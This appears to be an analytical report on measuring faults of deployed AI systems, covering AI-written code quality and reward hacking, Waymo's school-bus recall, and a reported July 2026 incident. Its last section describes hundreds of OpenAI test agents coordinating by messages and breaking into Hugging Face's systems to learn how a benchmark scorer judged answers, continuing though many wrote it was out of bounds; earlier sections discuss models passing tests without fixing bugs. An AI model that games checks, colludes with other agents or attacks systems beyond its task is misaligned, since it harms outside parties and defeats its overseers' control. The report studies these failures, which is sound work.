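### What a maintainer adds to the tests

*Between the Commits* (2026) examines session transcripts from a project in which AI wrote all the code. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude wrote code, a mistake was corrected before the code entered the project's history, so the repository has no record of it. Only four of these mistakes were in the code itself, and the other 11 were in the tests. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often check one specific change, so they may also reject a different solution that works.

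METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with maintainers' decisions. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 per cent of them.

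METR counted that 68 per cent as a score of 100 per cent, so a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these had poor style or broke other code, and others didn't solve the problem.

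Patches that pass the tests without solving the problem are the most relevant to reward hacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing patches for not solving the problem. This could mean the newer model had become better at satisfying tests without fixing bugs, but it could also be because maintainers had more of its passing patches to judge (51, compared with 30).

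The models had one attempt at each patch, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different now. The check is also noisy, since maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once accepted.

Outside such a study, a merge may involve no independent review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people working with AI had received no outside review or comment. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compares pull requests by agents and by people that were meant to make software faster. The median time to merge was 2.65 hours for those by people. For those by agents it was 0.03 hours, or about two minutes, which is seldom long enough to understand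 a change.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there, from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase. Adopting AI explained only part of this rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated a 1.46-fold gain.

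The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, while the revert rate stayed flat or fell slightly. But this revert rate is the share of all pull requests that undo an earlier one, not the share of AI-written changes that were later undone, so it can fall simply because output is growing. For example, if developers revert 1 per cent of changes two months after merging them, and they merge 10,000 changes in February and 12,500 in April, the 100 reverts in April are only 0.8 per cent of that month's changes.

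He and colleagues also found that developers who opened an AI-labelled pull request were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days than developers who opened other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The extra tendency towards fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Over the whole period, however, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with heavy AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold. The researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

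Other studies have also found few reverts of AI-written code. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1 per cent of Claude Code's commits (saved changes) and 1.6 per cent of human commits in the same projects. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* that the revert rate for AI-generated code at Google was about 0.9 times the rate for human code.

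A low revert rate is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because programmers often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the original. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 open-source repositories for up to 13 months. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0 per cent of agents' lines and 2.7 per cent of human lines. The rate of corrective changes of all kinds was 49 per cent higher for agents' lines (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 112 per cent). The estimated rate of reverts alone was 42 per cent higher, but the study had too few independent reverts to show which code was worse, with an interval from 43 per cent lower to 254 per cent higher.

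Methods matter a great deal here. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, repeated five published designs on 854,139 lines from 215 repositories, and could change each result by altering a single choice. Like Xia and Miller, they found no clear difference in how soon people or agents changed agents' code overall. But the higher rate of corrective changes depended on how researchers decided which commits were bug fixes. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. (Xia and Miller used rules backed by a language model, and their labels agreed closely with one author's on 100 commits.)

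Another choice is whether to treat each line as separate evidence. One commit can rewrite a thousand lines, which is much weaker evidence than a thousand separate decisions. When each line counted as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that code from the autonomous agent Devin changed sooner than human code, but only three did once Rahman and colleagues allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

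### Software has to reach users

Much of the extra code never becomes a production system, so it can't cause production bugs. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, matching those who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by 40 per cent, adding interactive agents took the increase to 140 per cent, and adding autonomous agents took it to 180 per cent.

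Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that in the later stages, projects rose by 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. New apps became more common in four app stores, but downloads and reviews didn't rise to match. The researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, so it may be fairer to compare the 30 per cent rise in releases with the 140 per cent figure than with the 180 per cent one.

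Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks such as reviewing and testing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more of one does little to replace the other. In a standard formula with that elasticity and equal weights on the two, tripling AI effort alone would raise output by only about 24 per cent.

Production bug counts are too low for unused software because nobody runs it often enough to find its faults. Counting bugs per line of code would therefore make a model look safer whenever people used it for apps that nobody downloads. Bugs per hour of use, or per thousand transactions, would be a better measure.

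Some evidence suggests that outcomes in production have got worse. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the vendor Faros. Incidents per pull request and bugs per developer both grew several times faster than the developers' productivity. More code could explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per pull request. However, the data come from the vendor's own panel, with no randomised comparison group, and other things may have changed over the same months.

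### Confounding by tasks, people and reviewers

AI and human code differ partly because they are written for different tasks. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that agents' pull requests may merge quickly because they are narrower in scope. But at Google, the median AI-generated C++ change was larger than the human one (89 lines versus 33) and contained more new code. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI adoption produced a clear increase in output only in repositories created since 2022. Code in a new system may have had fewer users and less time for faults to surface.

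Adoption isn't random either. Even before they used AI, that company's early adopters produced far more pull requests than other developers. Researchers could assign AI at random, but this has become harder. In a separate productivity study, METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who still take part may be those who benefit least from it.

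*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 151 professional developers, in which other developers later extended code written with or without AI. The experiment found no significant difference in maintainability. This is good evidence that AI use doesn't generally make code much harder to maintain, although the experiment didn't measure bugs in production.

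Production outcomes are also harder to interpret because reviewers remove faults before the code is deployed. Tran and colleagues compared 3.52 million changes at Google. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many blocking comment threads, which the author must resolve before submitting the code, and failed to build about 1.3 times as often. Their lower revert rate suggests that reviewers and automatic checks caught the extra faults. But the median AI-generated change was also 2.7 times as long, and the comment figure isn't adjusted for length, so reviewers may have had more code to comment on.

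Suppose a new model writes twice as many faulty changes as the old one, and reviewers learn to recognise its mistakes. The last column shows what could happen if the company instead kept the old model but overloaded its reviewers. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Per 1,000 changes | Old model | New model, reviewers catch more | Old model, overloaded reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty when written | 100 | 200 | 100 |
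| Caught before release | 80 (80%) | 180 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
| Faults that reach production | 20 | 20 | 40 |

A developer who trained on production bugs alone would see no reason to correct a new model that was twice as bad if production bugs stayed flat. The developer might also penalise an unchanged model if production bugs doubled because of its reviewers' workload.

The overloaded column is plausible. At the company with the doubling target, the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, which may have partly compensated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, also reports fewer human comments per thousand lines. Xia and Miller found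 that a repository's agent-written code needed about 6 per cent more maintenance, relative to its human-written code, for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests the repository merged without review. This is a correlation, but weaker interception would produce the same pattern.

A company can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by having two of them read the same sample independently. If one finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists, then the second reviewer caught two-thirds of the first one's faults. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all the faults in the sample, it contains about 75. The true number is probably higher, since both reviewers can miss the same well-hidden faults.

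### From a production bug to a trained habit

Suppose a payments system records some totals as zero, and an engineer finds code that catches every error and returns zero instead of reporting it. The engineer may suspect that the model learned to hide errors because crashing code failed its tests in training. To confirm this, the engineer has to show that the model wrote the code, that it often writes code like this, and that training rewarded it for doing so.

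It can be hard even to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code. The standard tool, git blame, shows the last commit that changed a line, which may not be the one that introduced the fault. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that programmers mix AI-written code with their own and don't always mark it. It also describes a case where the origin is clear, in which GitHub Copilot introduced a security risk into a networking tool called hysteria2 and a later Copilot-assisted commit removed it. This single case doesn't show how often Copilot makes that mistake.

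*Epistemological Debt* (2026) recounts Amazon's response to press reports that blamed AI for several incidents in March. Amazon said that none involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki. If Amazon is right, a search for faulty AI-written code would have missed the tool's part in that incident.

Engineers can fairly easily trace code that special-cases tests, because it often contains the tests' exact inputs, which they can search for. A hidden error may first appear weeks later, as a wrong total in another system.

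The closest thing to a complete trace concerns computing costs at Google. Google's tools record whether a person or an AI tool produced each byte of code. Tran and colleagues found that AI-generated C++ contained about twice as many loops as human code and made less use of shared libraries, which experts have already optimised. Over the year, the computing cost of mostly AI-written functions rose to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for mostly human-written ones. According to processor records, the AI-written functions also spent relatively more time on their own instructions and less in the libraries.

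This links a coding habit to a production cost, but it doesn't link the habit to training. The AI-written functions may have served different purposes, and the data combines several generations of models and tools. Tran and colleagues suspect that the default instructions were largely responsible. When they asked a model to rewrite 50 functions, specific feedback about inefficient code raised its average efficiency score from 0.294 to 0.385, still below the 0.5 that would have meant parity with the original code.

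Engineers could test for a habit by restoring the repository to its original state and giving the same model the original request 100 times. If it hides errors in 30 attempts and another model does so in 5 out of 100, the first has a stronger tendency to hide errors on that task. Engineers could then look for the pattern in high-scoring training outputs, as OpenAI did with goblins.

### The records this requires

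A replay is possible only if the company has kept the model version, the full prompt, the harness settings and a copy of the repository from that moment. The company also needs the model's original patch, separate from the reviewer's edits. Otherwise it may blame the model for faults the reviewer introduced, and it will have no record of those the reviewer removed. It also needs to link each merged change to the releases that contained it and to any later bug reports.

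Few companies seem to have all of this. The company that doubled its output didn't record which model each developer used. Of the 113 developers whose logs showed no AI use, 36 had submitted at least one pull request labelled as AI-written. Google's records are far more detailed, but Tran and colleagues combined autocomplete, chat and agents into a single category. Full records would also raise the privacy problem that slowed Anthropic's 2025 investigation.

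### A randomised test of an exploit patch

With such records, a developer could test whether a patch had stopped a model from special-casing tests and hiding errors. Within the same repositories, the system would randomly assign each coding request to the old or the patched version, without telling users or reviewers which version handled it. Both versions would face similar tasks, people and workloads.

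Auditors who also didn't know the version would examine a random sample of the original, pre-review patches. They would count every serious fault, including kinds that the patch wasn't meant to prevent. The analysis should also include requests that never led to a merge, since a model may avoid difficult tasks, as Composer did.

Auditing before review also means the experiment needs far fewer changes. If the old version writes faulty code in 20 per cent of its changes and the patched version in 10 per cent, auditing about 200 changes from each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Reverts are much rarer. If developers revert 1.1 per cent of the old version's changes, detecting a fall of one-fifth would take about 32,000 changes from each version, which together is more than the roughly 59,000 AI-labelled pull requests that the company in He and colleagues' study produced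 in 28 months. Both experiments would need more changes than these estimates, because changes in the same repository tend to succeed or fail together.

The developer should still monitor the merged code for faults that the auditors miss. The two versions may edit each other's work, in which case either could have caused a later bug. Assigning each repository to one version avoids this, but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

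The audit could finish within weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but collecting six months of bug reports on code it wrote would have taken until about four months after Opus 4.7 came out.

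## Waymo's crash record and its school-bus recall

Production bugs are hard to compare because companies rarely know how much the faulty code was used. Driving is easier to assess because use can be measured in miles and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its driverless mileage, and a federal order requires it to report crashes. Waymo says that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, with far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But in autumn 2025 a software release led some of the cars to drive past stopped school buses, and violations continued after an update meant to stop them.

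### The rule of three

Deaths are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to count quickly. Suppose each of *n* trials has the same small chance *p* of failure, and no trial affects another. The chance of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, whether the trials are journeys or chatbot conversations.

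Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as the benchmark. If each mile is a trial, the cars must drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that their rate is no worse.

A much safer car could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the human rate, we would expect 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22 per cent chance of none. A single death would raise the distance required to about 435 million miles, because the upper bound on the death rate after one death in *n* miles is 4.74/*n*.

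Waymo has now driven close to 275 million miles, but it doesn't publish deaths separately and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The total also combines many versions of the software. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the total grew by 50 million miles since the previous quarterly figures. At that pace, a single version would need more than 16 months to cover 275 million miles, but the release that caused the school-bus fault was in wide use for about two months.

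### Less severe crashes as earlier evidence

Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common than deaths, so a difference in their rates shows up sooner. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's human benchmarks and to the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without an event needed to show a rate no worse |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
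| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

The first three rates count vehicles involved in crashes where Waymo operates, while the last counts deaths across the country, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

Treating injuries as early evidence about deaths assumes that a car which prevents many injuries will also prevent many deaths. But a car might avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, very occasionally, misjudge something at high speed. The mix of crashes does change when software drives. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. So far the assumption seems cautious, because Waymo's reduction is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general.

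Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers caused all of these crashes, so the simulations may miss faults that only software has.

### Building the human benchmark

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers must count the same kinds of crash. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury. In 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police, so Waymo focuses its comparison on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags.

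The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, and leaves out freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes. Each crash falls into one of 11 types, such as a collision at an intersection or with a cyclist, so that Waymo's record can be compared with the benchmark for each type.

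The benchmark counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because counting crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles, the same rate as a robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles.

Finally, Waymo adjusts the human rate for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32 per cent go unreported, so the true human rate would be the police-reported rate divided by 0.68. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, and its reductions there are at least as large, so the correction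 can't explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

### Results with intervals

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. According to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, injury crashes at intersections were 96 per cent less frequent than for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). The newer data cover nearly five times the distance.

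| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury crash at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury in a rear-end crash | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36–58% |

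The first three pairs of counts follow from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says its cars avoided. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow. They also exclude any systematic error in the benchmark. The serious-injury count may rise, because Waymo marks a case as unknown until it obtains the police report.

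These figures include crashes regardless of fault. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes may be partly due to people driving into the back of robotaxis. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) cites independent research in which Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did.

### Objections to the comparison

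Waymo is assessing its own product, but its main method has passed peer review, and it publishes files that let outsiders repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, using about 50 million driverless miles. It found that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, almost the same as the company's own estimate, and 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

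The IIHS researchers judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 crashes they examined met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for the mileage. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish, which creates a selection effect. The paper instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but can't show whether a company has fewer crashes overall.

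Another objection is that the software keeps changing. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions of a technology, and that most of its miles are recent because the fleet has grown. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect of the whole programme, but it can hide a bad release. If the injury-crash rate had doubled over 25 million of the 271.3 million miles, there would have been about 17 more injury crashes, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 to about 80 per cent.

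Waymo also chooses where it drives, and analysts note that its cars use only urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Weighting the benchmark by location partly corrects for this, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. Waymo's injury-crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco (0.56 and 0.67 per million miles), but the human rate is much higher in San Francisco (6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix). If Waymo moved more of its driving to San Francisco, its overall percentage reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would rise even if its cars drove no better.

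The human average may also be too low a standard, since it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars with few safety features. Waymo says it is measuring the effect of replacing today's driving, and that nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent less frequent than for people driving recent models. This suggests that newer brakes and sensors account for little of the difference, although Waymo collaborated on the analysis.

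Infobae reports a different criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. He argues that overall figures can serve as publicity and draw attention away from unusual cases. The school-bus fault was one such case.

### How the school-bus fault worked

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do this, and the company explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to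 clear the way while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo doesn't say whether engineers had retrained a prediction model or rewritten code, so the fault may not strictly have been learned. But it posed the same problem as a learned fault. As with the GPT-4o update, a change to one part of the system upset the balance between two aims, here clearing the way and waiting for the bus. There is no evidence that training rewarded the cars for passing buses, so this was not an exploit.

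WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that an Atlanta television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video in September of a Waymo car driving around a school bus. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo later identified the first known case as one its own monitoring had recorded on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued too soon. Its engineers found the cause in October while examining a rise in such events.

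Counts of the violations differ by source. The Austin school district's bus cameras had recorded 19 by early December, and schools in Atlanta recorded another six. Waymo told NHTSA of 12 citations that it linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. A recorded violation doesn't always lead to a citation, and a district without cameras may have missed violations. In one Austin case, according to a district letter quoted by Government Technology, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

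None of the violations that Waymo linked to the fault caused a collision, so its crash figures don't include them. Even if three of them had injured a child, Waymo's injury crashes would have risen only from 183 to 186, and the overall reduction would still have rounded to 82 per cent. The reduction in pedestrian injuries would have fallen more, from 93 to about 89 per cent. An accurate overall rate can therefore show almost nothing about a dangerous mistake in one uncommon situation.

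The same is true of two later recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. The other recall, also described by NHTSA, concerned cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted its freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. Its published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it couldn't have revealed the freeway fault.

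### The update and the violations that followed

Waymo sent its cars a software fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for a school bus, and it also changes other aspects of how the cars behave around buses. In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It owned them all and had already updated them, so the recall required no further repairs.

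The Austin district wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred that month after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the school day, and Waymo refused. These five cases are weak evidence that the correction failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

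Later cases are harder to dismiss. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed near a school bus but didn't stop completely while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent reported in *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* that the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations by January, seven with children visible. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the software update.

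The best-documented case happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students. Its software then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

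In January the car moved because a person had given it a wrong answer about the signals, whereas in the fault described in the recall report it moved because its software gave priority to clearing the way. Waymo and the Austin district had also been collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that recognising the signals was a problem too. The November correction may have removed the original cause without making the cars wait reliably for school buses.

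Five human-driven vehicles also passed the same bus, three of them before the remote assistant answered and before another car passed on the right. Human drivers are clearly an imperfect standard here. Waymo says it is confident that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, but it hasn't published the rates behind that claim. A fault in Waymo's software can also affect the whole fleet at once, unlike one driver's bad habit. The rule of three is less reliable after an update, because a long record with the old software doesn't show how often the new software fails.

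### Testing whether the correction generalised

Failures around school buses should be quicker to measure than deaths. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If there were 3,000 encounters a week and the old software failed in one of every 1,000, one week without a violation would show that the new rate was no higher. Showing that it had fallen to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or about ten weeks.

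That calculation works only if Waymo can recognise every violation. A car that fails to recognise a bus's signals may record the encounter as ordinary traffic, so the bus's own cameras are a useful independent check. The encounters also need to include different roads, buses, light patterns and directions of approach, because ten weeks of success on wide, well-lit streets wouldn't show that the cars stop reliably on other streets.

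On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later violations. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The total number of incidents is not public, and opening an investigation does not mean NHTSA has found that the correction failed.

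A failure rate may have fallen after an update even if most of the incidents happened after it. For example, if cameras recorded 12 violations in the nine school weeks before an update and 18 in the 27 school weeks after it, 60 per cent of the violations would have happened after the update, but the weekly rate would have halved. If the fleet had also grown, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further. However, a correction that only halves the rate still leaves many failures.

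Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Before the update, it received 12 related citations in about seven weeks. If that rate had continued, the chance of going two school weeks without a citation would have been roughly 4 per cent. Several months without one, even allowing for the summer holiday, would be good evidence of improvement if police were still issuing citations as readily. Violations continued for at least two months after the November correction, so any improvement could have come from later changes to the software or to remote assistance.

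NHTSA could distinguish between these explanations by grouping the violations by cause and comparing each group with the number of bus encounters before and after every update. If cars with the correction still moved because they calculated that they were blocking a bus, the correction failed in some of the situations it was meant for. If the remaining violations came from unrecognised signals or wrong answers by remote assistants, the correction may have worked as designed but addressed too few of the causes. NHTSA could also use the encounter counts to check whether violations had fallen only because Waymo was sending fewer cars past schools.

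## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased model drove most of the attack, so it wasn't strictly a deployment outcome. But it harmed an outside company, and OpenAI used it to look for faults in what its models had learned, as Waymo did with its school-bus violations. OpenAI had to draw conclusions about its training from a single severe incident, whereas Waymo had enough violations to compare before and after an update.

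### The attack and its motive

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

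METR concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than stealing answers as it had first seemed. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for a way to pass the test. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They had already worked out the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

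OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' interest in the scorer too, but lists the search for solutions online as a main cause. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping solutions off the internet would help against agents searching for answers, but not against agents that already have the answers and are trying to find out how the scorer will judge them.

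*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the general point that a developer has to know why a model did something before choosing a fix. A simple block may be enough if the model was confused, but a model that intends to get past its controls will look for another way. Confusion explains little of the Hugging Face attack. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was out of bounds but carried on.

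METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had sometimes been misleading.

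### What one incident can establish

A single incident proves that a behaviour is possible. The July incident showed that hundreds of agents with separate tasks can join in an attack that nobody had asked for, at least for these models under these conditions. Before then, a developer could have doubted this.

An incident can also suggest which conditions contribute to a behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that were allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion. These conditions overlap, because an agent with an impossible task tends to work for longer, so it isn't possible to tell from the records alone how much each contributed.

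After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This suggests that the agents' surroundings mattered a lot, although OpenAI hasn't published the starting rate. It also complicates METR's finding that the agents could tell the attack was out of bounds without special instructions, because they seem to have been much more likely to hold back when their surroundings reinforced that knowledge.

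The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such attacks happen. The 700 attackers were more than half of the agents that exchanged messages, but only 3.5 per cent of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and less than 1 per cent if it launched 80,000. None of these percentages is a reliable rate, because the agents influenced one another, which makes the attack closer to one observation than to 700. One agent set up the main message board, over 50 had found it within a few hours, and some dropped their objections when others told them to go ahead.

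One observed attack gives only a very rough estimate of the attack rate. If attacks happen independently at a constant average rate, seeing one in a given period gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.025 to 5.6 attacks per period, a range of about 220-fold.

A quiet period afterwards is equally hard to interpret. If serious incidents happen on average once every six months and a developer's fix does nothing, the chance of two months without one is still about 72 per cent. Pausing training and testing also gives the agents fewer opportunities to cause an incident.

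OpenAI did not need a precise rate to justify a pause, because the attack was severe and another might be worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

### Whether the incident was rare

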